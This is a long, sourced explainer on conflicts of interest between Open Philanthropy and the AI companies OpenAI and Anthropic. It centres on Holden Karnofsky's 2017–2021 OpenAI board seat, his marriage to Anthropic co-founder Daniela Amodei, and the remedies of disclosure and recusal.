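# Conflicts of interest between OpenAI, Anthropic and their shared funder, Open Philanthropy

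## The two AI companies, their shared funder and what a conflict of interest is

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaker that took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Since 2015 it has been one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on the risks of artificial intelligence, and it has had close ties to two competing AI companies. Its chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2017 to 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its grants on AI policy, sat on the board of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, until May 2024. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic.

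Calling Open Philanthropy the two companies' shared funder is slightly imprecise. OpenAI received a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2017, while Anthropic received an investment from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. The EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good with one's money and career, lists Moskovitz among the investors in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. The grant and the investment raise different questions because an investor has a claim on a company's future profits and a donor doesn't.

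### Who pays and who decides at Open Philanthropy

Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, gives with his wife, Cari Tuna, through a private foundation called Good Ventures. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an account of a conversation with Tuna. Good Ventures has no employees. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and recommend some of them, and a separate legal entity, most commonly the Good Ventures Foundation, pays out the money. An "Open Philanthropy grant" is therefore usually Good Ventures' money. Tuna and Moskovitz also cover Open Philanthropy's running costs.

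This check is weaker because some of the same people sit on both sides. Good Ventures' *Governance* page lists a board of three: Tuna as chair, Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. Open Philanthropy has two boards, one for the company that employs its grantmakers and one for its nonprofit research arm. Tuna chairs both, and Moskovitz sits on both alongside Alexander Berger, the current chief executive. Makan also used to sit on the research arm's board, but Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* page now lists Rakesh Mehta instead. In practice, Tuna and Moskovitz can turn down a recommendation, but the staff choose which recommendations reach them.

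That is where Karnofsky and Muehlhauser had their influence, since neither is on the Good Ventures board. Karnofsky and Berger ran Open Philanthropy together for a time. According to the EA Forum, Karnofsky oversaw grants on AI safety, biosecurity and the long-term future, and Berger oversaw those on global health and development.

The organisation grew out of a 2011 partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded. GiveWell (2017) dates Open Philanthropy's independence to June 2017, three months after the OpenAI grant became public. Other donors came late, so during the years of the two board seats Open Philanthropy worked mainly for the couple behind Good Ventures. In its press release on the change of name, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving since 2014 at more than $4 billion. Donors other than Good Ventures supplied just over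 $100 million of that in 2024 and more than twice as much in 2025.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, as Open Philanthropy (2017) summarised it when announcing the grant, was to build safe AI and spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. It later added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, but the nonprofit's board stayed in control. That board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Altman soon returned. It could do so, TIME explained, because OpenAI's directors had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders. (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit.)

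The board was also small. OpenAI's tax filing for 2020 lists eight directors, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Three of them, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky was one of the other five, so his seat gave him some influence.

Anthropic was founded in 2021. All seven of its co-founders had left OpenAI the year before, according to *Anthropic*, Pasricha's organisation chart of the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic defines that benefit in its charter as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

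How much this form binds the directors is debatable. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the company's governance as its outside lawyers, describe the form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as one that allows a board to pursue profit and public benefit together. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its first public sale of shares, uses stronger language, stating that the company is "required to balance" them. Neither description specifies how much weight each should get. When Anthropic first explained its governance in detail, it conceded that the form does not make directors answerable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. To address this, it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets the trustees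 elect some, and later most, of the directors. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*.

### The people who link them

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He then joined Anthropic, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company commits to having in place as its models become more capable. He started in January 2025, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), and Anthropic did not announce the hire.

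Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Her brother Dario is its chief executive and a director. According to Contrary Research, he was previously OpenAI's vice-president of research, and she was its vice-president of safety and policy. Their personal ties to Open Philanthropy are older than the companies' rivalry. In March 2017 Daniela Amodei was engaged to Karnofsky, and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a house with Karnofsky and advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Daniela Amodei also helped bring the funder and its chief executive together. When Karnofsky left for Carnegie, Moskovitz thanked her for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and his wife. The remark appears with Karnofsky's post *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*.

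According to his Open Philanthropy biography, Muehlhauser joined in 2015 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where he had been executive director. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, had once worked at Open Philanthropy. She joined OpenAI's board in September 2021, around the time Karnofsky left, and took part in the decision to remove Altman. Hetzner (2024) calls her one of the ringleaders. In her resignation statement, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and was not motivated by a wish to slow OpenAI's work.

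### What counts as a conflict

A conflict of interest is a private interest or second duty that could improperly influence someone's official decisions, or could reasonably appear to. A person can have one without having done anything wrong. For example, a judge has a conflict as soon as they are assigned a lawsuit brought by their sister, and hearing the case would be a mistake even if they ruled fairly.

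Ethics codes commonly distinguish actual, potential and perceived conflicts. If a director of an AI company is married to the head of a rival, the conflict is potential while the board discusses its office lease, because the interest exists but no decision it could affect has come up yet. The conflict becomes actual when the board considers whether to rush out a product to beat the rival's. A perceived conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect, whether or not it exists. If the couple had divorced and the spouse had left the rival, but no outsider knew, only a perceived conflict would remain.

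Loeber records that Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife was helping to start Anthropic. By the definitions above, the conflict would have become actual as soon as the board considered anything that affected Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy's ties to the two companies involve three kinds of interest, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

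A decision-maker has a personal interest when they, or someone close to them, stand to gain or lose from the decision. Marriage and share ownership both create one. Karnofsky has written that his wife held equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so their household had a stake in two competing companies.

A person can have divided duties without standing to gain privately. Muehlhauser owed Anthropic loyalty as a director, and he owed Open Philanthropy, his employer, an honest judgement about which AI policies deserved its money. If a strict new law on AI developers had been good for the world but expensive for Anthropic, those duties would have conflicted even if he owned no shares in the company and had no relatives there.

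A funder has a conflict of interest as an organisation when it pays for work across a whole field, such as research and advocacy on AI regulation, while its own people help govern one of the companies in that field. Grantees may soften their criticism of that company without being asked, and outsiders may discount what the grantees publish. Recusing one employee from a grant decision does little to solve this, because the grantees still know who funds them.

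A funder's board seat can become a conflict of interest when the funder and the company disagree, because the person holding both posts then has to choose between them. If the two want the same thing, a shared director serves both. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that the case for the OpenAI grant rested on the partnership, and above all on the chance to play a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. On the same page, it added that it would not be surprised by future disagreements with OpenAI's leaders.

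### What a director owes, and the usual remedies

Directors owe the organisation they govern a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of personal or outside ones. They also owe it a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before making decisions. They must keep its secrets, which lawyers usually treat as part of the duty of loyalty, though a board cannot check what directors say at home. At an AI company, those secrets include unreleased models, fundraising plans and the names of people it hopes to hire, all of which a competitor would like to know.

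The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owed an unusual kind of loyalty, because it was to a mission of safe AI for everyone. Their job was to pursue that mission through OpenAI. A director could argue, perhaps correctly, that a second safety-minded company would advance the mission, but that would not justify favouring the competitor in OpenAI's boardroom or passing it information.

There are four usual remedies for a conflict of interest. The mildest is disclosure, which means telling the people who rely on a decision about the decision-maker's interest in it. Open Philanthropy uses relationship disclosures, which state personal ties between its staff and a grantee. Karnofsky has said that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning his conflict when he was unsure whether the other person knew about it. Disclosure does not remove the interest, and it helps only if the listener can act on the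 information.

Recusal goes further, because the person takes no part in the decision. In its strict form, they don't vote, join the discussion or see the papers. Recusal works well when a conflict affects only a few decisions, such as a single grant, but badly for a director whose spouse runs a main competitor, because competition affects hiring, fundraising and release dates. A director who is recused from all of those decisions can hardly fulfil the duty of care.

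Divestment means selling or giving away the asset that creates the interest. It can remove a shareholding but not a marriage, and one spouse cannot sell what the other owns. Resignation, the strongest of the four measures, ends one of the competing duties. The person keeps the marriage and the shares but no longer holds the office that made them a problem. However, the board loses a director, and a funder may lose its voice in the company.

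### Who held which post, 2017 to 2026

Karnofsky was both an OpenAI director and the husband of an Anthropic co-founder only in 2021. Anthropic was founded in May of that year, according to the EA Forum, and Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn, according to Loeber, so the overlap lasted roughly four to eight months. It lasted less than a year even if Anthropic was founded in January. Karnofsky spent much longer, from 2017 to 2020, helping to oversee OpenAI while it employed Dario Amodei.

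Anthropic announced that Muehlhauser had left its board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, but it is unclear when he joined. It is therefore also unclear whether Open Philanthropy had staff on both companies' boards at the same time in 2021. That would have been close to an interlocking directorate, in which competing companies have the same person, or representatives of the same organisation, on their boards.

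A question mark in the table marks a date that remains unsettled.

| Person | Post or tie | From | To | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Head, later co-head, of Open Philanthropy | Before 2017 | ? (left the staff in 2024) | Berkman Klein Center |
| Holden Karnofsky | Director of OpenAI | 2017, month ? | Autumn 2021, day ? | Open Philanthropy; Loeber |
| Holden Karnofsky | Husband of Daniela Amodei | ? (engaged by March 2017, married by autumn 2021) | Continuing | Open Philanthropy; Loeber |
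| Holden Karnofsky | OpenAI director while his wife was an Anthropic co-founder | 2021, month ? (perhaps May) | Autumn 2021, day ? | EA Forum; Loeber |
| Holden Karnofsky | Member of Open Philanthropy's board | ? | ? (stayed on in 2024, since gone) | *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*; Coefficient Giving |
| Holden Karnofsky | Technical staff, Anthropic | January 2025 | Continuing | Mathews and Goldman |
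| Daniela Amodei | OpenAI staff | ? | 2020 | Pasricha |
| Daniela Amodei | Co-founder and president of Anthropic | 2021, month ? | Continuing | Anthropic |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI staff | ? (there by March 2017) | 2020 | Open Philanthropy; Pasricha |
| Dario Amodei | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | 2021, month ? | Continuing | Anthropic |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Open Philanthropy staff | 2015 (head of AI policy grants from ?) | ? (there in May 2024) | Open Philanthropy; Anthropic |
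| Luke Muehlhauser | Director of Anthropic | ? | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy staff | ? | ? (before September 2021) | Loeber |
| Helen Toner | Director of OpenAI | 8 September 2021 | November 2023 | Loeber; Toner |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Main funder of Open Philanthropy, with Cari Tuna | Before 2017 | Continuing | Coefficient Giving |

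## The 2017 grant that gave Open Philanthropy a seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a different proposal. According to the March 2017 grant announcement, OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board, where he and one other director would jointly oversee its work on safety and governance.

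The $30 million was general support, which OpenAI could spend on any of its work, though it had asked about money for safety. The published terms reserved none of the grant for safety research, and most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy expected the money to do some good by itself, but its case for the grant depended on the partnership, and so in practice on Karnofsky.

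### What Open Philanthropy wanted from the seat

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that might build transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It looked for organisations outside academia and government that were openly working towards such systems, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, fit best. A third company, Vicarious, published too little about its research for Open Philanthropy to be confident that it fit. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

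Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), intensive study of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that worried about AI risk, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees.

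The grant was far larger than others in the same field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit Muehlhauser had once run, got $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million over three years in 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. OpenAI's grant was eight times the institute's 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy expected the size to surprise readers and wrote that communicating its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". One reason it gave was that OpenAI had significant income from elsewhere, so the grant would not make up too much of its funding.

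Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, when it would consider renewing the grant. It would ask whether OpenAI appeared to be a significant positive force for reducing AI risk "and/or" whether its own involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI to become one. The "and/or" made these tests loose, because Open Philanthropy could have renewed a grant to a company it did not consider good for safety, provided that Karnofsky seemed to be improving it. Open Philanthropy would also have been partly reviewing the performance of Karnofsky, who ran the organisation.

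### The house on Delano Avenue

OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both lived with Karnofsky and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed this at the bottom of the grant page, along with Karnofsky's engagement to Daniela Amodei.

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal*, in an account that To Vima published in 2026, describe the house as it was a year before the grant. It was a townhouse on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, and Daniela Amodei, who then worked at the payments company Stripe, lived there too. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder who had met her at Stripe, often visited. In 2015 he had tried and failed to recruit Dario Amodei and another housemate for OpenAI's founding team, but Dario joined the lab by mid-2016.

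In early 2016, Brockman, Dario Amodei and Karnofsky debated at the house how to build AI. Brockman thought its makers should tell the whole American public what was coming. The other two had doubts, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first. The grant page describes a similar difference between OpenAI, which had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and Open Philanthropy, which thought institutions might need to keep some major breakthroughs secure. By March 2017, Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement between the two organizations.

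A co-founder of OpenAI and the head of Open Philanthropy had been discussing AI for at least a year before the grant. Open Philanthropy counted this sort of familiarity in the grant's favour. Near the top of the grant page, it wrote that "informal relationships" between the two staffs, along with their shared city, would help the organisations communicate. It disclosed the same friendships at the bottom of the page.

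None of the housemates could have owned shares in OpenAI then, because it was a nonprofit. An OpenAI tax filing that ProPublica published lists Karnofsky as a director with no pay. The personal interests in 2017 were less direct. The grant would help fund the lab where Amodei and Christiano worked, and would put a friend on the board above them.

### Where the ties touched the decision

The best evidence that the ties affected the decision is Open Philanthropy's statement that it had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". At least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also listed its technical advisers among the people it consulted while working on the grant.

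That does not prove that Amodei or Christiano recommended their own employer, because Open Philanthropy did not name the advisers it asked and may have had others. But if the two OpenAI researchers had stayed out of the discussion, that would have been an obvious thing to mention on a page that disclosed where they worked and lived. The advice has also held up well, since OpenAI became one of the most important AI companies in the world, and advisers with no stake in the company might well have named it too.

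Open Philanthropy did look beyond this circle. Its staff visited OpenAI's office, talked to its leaders and consulted other organisations, including AI labs and safety groups. Those conversations could have been a real check, but Open Philanthropy did not report what anyone told it.

It is also unclear who led the investigation. Open Philanthropy stated only that the grant investigator had reviewed the page but not written it. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, about a $25,000 grant that month, used nearly the same sentence but named the investigator, Daniel Dewey. Open Philanthropy also did not mention any recusal from the OpenAI decision by Karnofsky or the advisers.

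Critics have inferred from this that nobody recused themselves. They are probably right, because Karnofsky had already explained why he disliked recusal. In a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay on "hits-based giving", which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously, he wrote that he lived with friends who shared his interest in doing good effectively. A policy of asking friends to recuse themselves from advising him or seeking support would have deprived him of some of the opinions he valued most. He argued that if a few projects account for most of a funder's impact, excluding those people's ideas could greatly reduce that impact.

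He instead proposed safeguards that would not require staff to recuse themselves. Staff should always tell decision-makers about relevant connections and look hard for opposing views before deciding. They should also try to understand the main issues themselves, consider how their relationships might be distorting their judgement, and get input from colleagues without such ties.

The argument is weak because it assumes that a recused adviser must stay silent. A funder can listen to everything a conflicted adviser has to say and then let somebody else decide. That would have been awkward in 2017, since Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and was part of the deal, but Tuna and Moskovitz could have asked an outsider to assess the proposal. It is not known whether they did. Good Ventures repeated the terms and the reasoning in its own notice of the grant but did not mention the personal ties. In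 August 2017, five months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations.

There is much less evidence for some critics' stronger suspicion that friendship produced the grant. Open Philanthropy believed that AI might transform the world within decades and that the leading labs would shape the outcome. A funder with those beliefs had good reason to want a board seat at one of them, regardless of who its chief executive lived with. Of the two labs it had singled out, DeepMind already belonged to Google, while OpenAI was a nonprofit that took donations and had asked for one. The friendships may have made Open Philanthropy more trusting. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself, and a person's housemates are likely to have some effect on that kind of judgement.

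### When Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI

Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI after it received the grant. According to Fortune's *Daniela Amodei*, she started in 2018 and was first an engineering manager and vice-president of people, then senior vice-president of safety and policy. Hagey and Jin write in To Vima that Brockman recruited her the year after she married Karnofsky, which, given Fortune's date, puts the wedding in 2017.

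The grant therefore came before her job, when OpenAI employed Karnofsky's fiancée's brother but not yet her. OpenAI probably hired her because Brockman had known her since Stripe and thought she would be good at the work, though a suspicious reader might ask whether it did so to please a director who also ran one of its funders.

Whatever the motive, the hire made Karnofsky's position harder, because he now sat on the board of an organisation that employed his wife as well as his brother-in-law. When she later became responsible for safety and policy, her job overlapped with the area Open Philanthropy had said he would oversee. An ordinary company would expect such a director to stay out of decisions about his wife's pay, promotion and budget. At OpenAI he would also have needed to stay out of judgements about how well it was handling safety, which he had joined the board to make.

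### The argument over the price

The grant drew criticism within weeks. Some people had called the board seat cheap, since $30 million was only 3% of the roughly $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Hoffman (2017) argued that the low price was the problem. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI barely needed the money, it must have been getting something else from the deal, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman worried that a year later, people deciding where to put their resources would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grantees and conclude that the experts approved of it.

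Replying to a commenter, Hoffman argued that the grant was also bad for safety if the money did matter to OpenAI, because it was then helping to scale up an organisation that made AI more dangerous.

Some commenters on Hoffman's post defended the grant, but for different reasons. One, who disclosed a friendship with "the strongest link" between the two organisations, asked for evidence that OpenAI needed anybody's blessing, since it had famous founders, all the funding it needed and all the talent it wanted. This commenter suggested that OpenAI might have been willing to give Karnofsky a seat for free, and charged for it only to make it easier to refuse others. Another commenter pointed out that pledges are not cash, so $30 million might be a large share of what OpenAI could spend. This commenter added that the three years could be a trial, with more money to follow if the partnership worked.

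By 2019 OpenAI had raised only about $130 million of the $1 billion pledged. If Open Philanthropy had paid its $30 million in full by then, it had supplied nearly a quarter of the total. Elon Musk, until then OpenAI's main financial supporter, left in early 2018, according to Hagey and Jin in To Vima. Most of the grant's three-year term still remained. The claim that OpenAI did not depend on the grant was reasonable in March 2017, when it seemed to have a billion dollars coming, but it was less true a year later.

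Even so, OpenAI would probably have survived without the grant. It could have looked for another donor or turned to investors earlier than it did. The $30 million may simply have let it remain a pure nonprofit for a little longer. If so, the grant had only a small effect on the speed of AI development, and could have either increased or reduced it.

Hoffman's worry about endorsement is harder to dismiss. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff belonged to effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and career. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a critical account of the movement, describes how online forums for effective altruism and AI safety encouraged people to work at the leading labs, especially those that seemed to need more safety-minded staff, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. A large grant from the movement's biggest funder can only have helped OpenAI look like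 a respectable choice. It is unknown how many people the grant swayed, and some of them did useful safety research once they arrived.

Hoffman's objection would stand even if Karnofsky had known nobody at OpenAI. A separate complaint is that Open Philanthropy bought influence at a company where Karnofsky's friends worked. *Gods and Demons* makes a broader charge against effective altruists in Silicon Valley, who largely worked, lived and went out with one another and "played fast and loose with personal and professional boundaries". That charge concerns a whole social scene and does not settle whether this grant was sound.

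The usual defense, that such ties are normal in a small field, has a lot of merit. In 2017 few people worked on the risks of advanced AI, many of them lived around San Francisco, and a funder that avoided everyone its staff knew socially would have had few people left to ask. But this does not explain why Open Philanthropy could not find one person without such ties to take responsibility for its largest AI grant. An outside assessment would have cost a trivial amount compared with the $30 million grant.

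### What came of the seat

The strongest defence of the grant is that it put an advocate for safety on OpenAI's board. That defence depends on what Karnofsky did there, and little about this is public, partly because directors have to keep board business confidential. One defender of the grant who had discussed it with him said, in general terms, that he had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. That is what a safety advocate should do, but the description is too vague to show that OpenAI did anything differently as a result.

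In November 2019, according to Hagey and Jin in To Vima, Altman emailed the board, on which Karnofsky sat, about the promotion of Karnofsky's brother-in-law, Dario Amodei, to vice-president of research. Amodei would report directly to Altman and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. He had also agreed not to denigrate projects that others wanted to back but he did not believe in.

A few months later, before anyone had left to start Anthropic, Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of plotting against him by encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. Both denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, sat on that board. Hagey and Jin do not report whether he stepped back from either matter. A careful board would have wanted him to, since both concerned people he could hardly be expected to judge impartially.

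The three-year grant ended in 2020. OpenAI's nonprofit received only about $2.7 million in contributions that year, according to ProPublica, too little to include a renewal on the same scale. Karnofsky still stayed on the board until 2021, when he left because of his wife's role at Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant but did not promise to publish the results. As of April 2024, seven years after the announcement, it had not added a review to the grant's page, though its staff may well have written one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy concluded that the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, the question it set itself in 2017.

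In a January 2023 interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky rejected the idea that OpenAI had been bad for the world, though he called the question "highly debatable". He accepted that faster progress in AI has the drawback of leaving less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set good precedents, and he guessed that a company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He defended the grant separately, saying that much of its purpose had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He said this had brought benefits, but he did not name a decision that had gone differently because he was there. He was also judging a deal in which he had held the board seat himself, and his wife, by his own account, had held equity in OpenAI.

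## Karnofsky's OpenAI seat and his wife's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky's marriage created two conflicts of interest at OpenAI. Until late 2020, he helped to supervise the company while it employed his wife and her brother. They then left to start Anthropic, a competitor, and he remained a director of OpenAI for most of 2021 while his wife was building the new company. The first conflict is less well known, but it lasted longer and probably affected more of the board's work.

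### Family in senior management

The most important job of OpenAI's board was to judge the chief executive, Sam Altman, and decide whether he kept his post. Altman, like any chief executive, had a large say in the pay and promotion of his vice-presidents, who included Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario. As a board member, Karnofsky therefore had power over someone who had power over his wife. Even if neither man ever used that power, Karnofsky had a private reason to stay on good terms with the person he was supposed to oversee.

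Staying out of decisions about his wife's pay would have removed only a small part of Karnofsky's conflict of interest. In March 2019 OpenAI had about 100 staff, whose work OpenAI (2019) divided into capabilities (what AI systems can do), safety and policy. By 2020 his wife was running safety and policy, and her brother was setting the direction of the research with Ilya Sutskever, according to OpenAI (2020). Almost any board discussion of OpenAI's performance therefore involved the work of Karnofsky's wife or brother-in-law.

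This mattered most when the Amodeis fell out with Altman. Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes reporting that Dario Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, including keeping the "merge-and-assist" clause. In that clause of its charter, OpenAI promised to join forces with a like-minded organisation instead of racing it, even if OpenAI's investors got nothing. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times account of a later attempt to push Altman out. Before leaving to form Anthropic, a senior scientist went to the board with other researchers to seek Altman's removal, and they gave up and left after they failed. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the attempt.

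That passage did not name the scientist, but the description fits Dario Amodei. If he was the scientist, he was asking directors, including his brother-in-law Karnofsky, to remove the chief executive.

Nobody has reported what Karnofsky did, and he had no good options. He would have been siding with either his family, if he supported the researchers, or his wife's boss, if he supported Altman. Stepping aside would have avoided both suspicions, but he would then have been silent in an argument partly about safety, which Open Philanthropy had put him on the board to speak up for. The attempt failed, so the family tie evidently did not give the Amodeis control of the board, but this is weak evidence about Karnofsky himself because he had only one vote.

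### Whether a spouse's stake counted

OpenAI wrote rules about directors' financial interests in March 2019, when it created OpenAI LP, the for-profit partnership that took over most of its staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, set at 100 times their investment for the first investors. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

The rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes in the partnership at the same time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions in which the interests of the limited partners (investors and employees) might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI gave payouts to these partners as an example.

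Daniela Amodei held equity in OpenAI. It is unclear whether her stake counted as Karnofsky's under these rules, because OpenAI's published summary covers board members who "hold" stakes and does not mention spouses. The partnership's contracts may have defined "hold" more fully.

Read literally, the rules would have let Karnofsky vote on a payout to employees, including his wife, because the stake was in her name. That would have defeated the rules' purpose, since a couple normally benefits from money that either spouse receives. Even under the literal reading, he may have had a conflict, because he may have owned part of her stake. In California, where OpenAI is based, spouses jointly own what either earns during the marriage unless they agree otherwise.

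If Karnofsky counted as holding a stake, OpenAI may have broken its own rule that only a minority of directors could hold one. It had eight directors in March 2019, so the limit was three. Sutskever had equity, which lawyers asked him about in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (2025). Greg Brockman, another employee, probably had some too, while Altman has said that he never took any. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was a director whose charitable foundation had invested. Counting both Hoffman and Karnofsky would probably have brought the total to four. OpenAI presumably thought it was following its rule, so it probably left out at least one of them.

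Even on a strict reading, the voting rule was aimed at conflicts between the mission and financial returns, and did not clearly stop a director from judging the performance of his wife's department or her manager. It also covered only stakes in OpenAI's partnership, so these rules allowed a director whose household owned part of a competitor to vote on everything.

There is some evidence that Karnofsky did not want the for-profit structure that gave his wife her equity. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, who worked for Elon Musk and later joined OpenAI's board, emailed Musk about a conversation with Altman. According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), she wrote that Altman had described Karnofsky as "irked by the move to for-profit" and possibly willing to give more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This account is third-hand and dates from before Daniela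 Amodei worked at OpenAI, but it does not fit the theory that Karnofsky wanted the seat to make his family rich. How he voted on the partnership in 2019 is not public.

### From the Amodeis' departure to Karnofsky's

OpenAI staff learned at a meeting in December 2020 that Dario Amodei was leaving, and OpenAI announced it publicly on 29 December. The company wrote that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on products and more on research. Altman looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come". OpenAI did not name Daniela Amodei, but *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) confirms that she was in the group that left in late 2020. Mathews and Goldman add that the group thought OpenAI was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research.

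The date the new project became a company is less clear. TIME gives only the year, 2021. The EA Forum gives May, but that could be the date of the company's public debut rather than its incorporation, since the founders had been planning since at least the previous December.

It is also unclear exactly when the overlap ended. OpenAI issued no press release when Karnofsky left. Loeber found, from archived copies of OpenAI's website, that Karnofsky's name disappeared from the list of directors between October and November 2021. The website was not always up to date, so he may have left some weeks earlier. The 2021 tax filing does not narrow down the date, because it lists everyone who was a director at any time that year.

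Counting from the staff meeting rather than Anthropic's founding, Karnofsky kept his OpenAI seat for up to 11 months after OpenAI knew that members of his family were leaving to set up another AI organisation. This is partly excusable because the announcement was friendly, and in January 2021 a reasonable person could have believed that a small research group would work alongside OpenAI rather than against it. That was much harder to believe once the group had raised $124 million.

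The board was also able to recruit during that time, and in May 2021 it appointed Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman who had co-written legislation on a national AI strategy (OpenAI, 2021). Karnofsky may have been waiting for a suitable successor, which would be a respectable reason to stay a little longer. It would not explain why he needed to stay fully involved, if he did. Nobody has reported whether he kept attending meetings or receiving the board's papers.

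Karnofsky's position may have been even more awkward before the staff meeting. Daniela Amodei must have decided to leave some time earlier, and Karnofsky, her husband, very probably knew. A director would ordinarily be expected to tell the rest of the board that several senior people were about to leave together, but a husband would ordinarily be expected to keep his wife's plans to himself. The Amodeis may have told Altman as soon as they had decided, in which case Karnofsky had no secret to keep. There is no public account of when he found out or whom he told.

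### What a competitor could have learned

By 2021 OpenAI had confidential information that would have been useful to a competitor. It had released GPT-3, then its most powerful language model, in May 2020, and soon afterwards began selling access to its models. A director could expect to see at least some of the sales figures, from which Anthropic could have judged whether the business was worth entering. Plans for the next models would have shown which methods OpenAI trusted and how much computing power it thought they needed. If Anthropic had known OpenAI's fundraising plans, it could have timed its own approach to the same investors. It could also have used news of unhappy staff to choose whom to recruit.

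At first, though, Karnofsky could have told the Amodeis little they didn't already know. Dario Amodei had worked on GPT-3 and had helped set OpenAI's research direction until the month he left. As OpenAI started new projects, their knowledge would have gone out of date and a current director's would have become more valuable. The conflict therefore got worse the longer Karnofsky stayed.

There is no known evidence that Karnofsky passed confidential OpenAI information to his wife or to Anthropic, and no public record of OpenAI accusing him of it.

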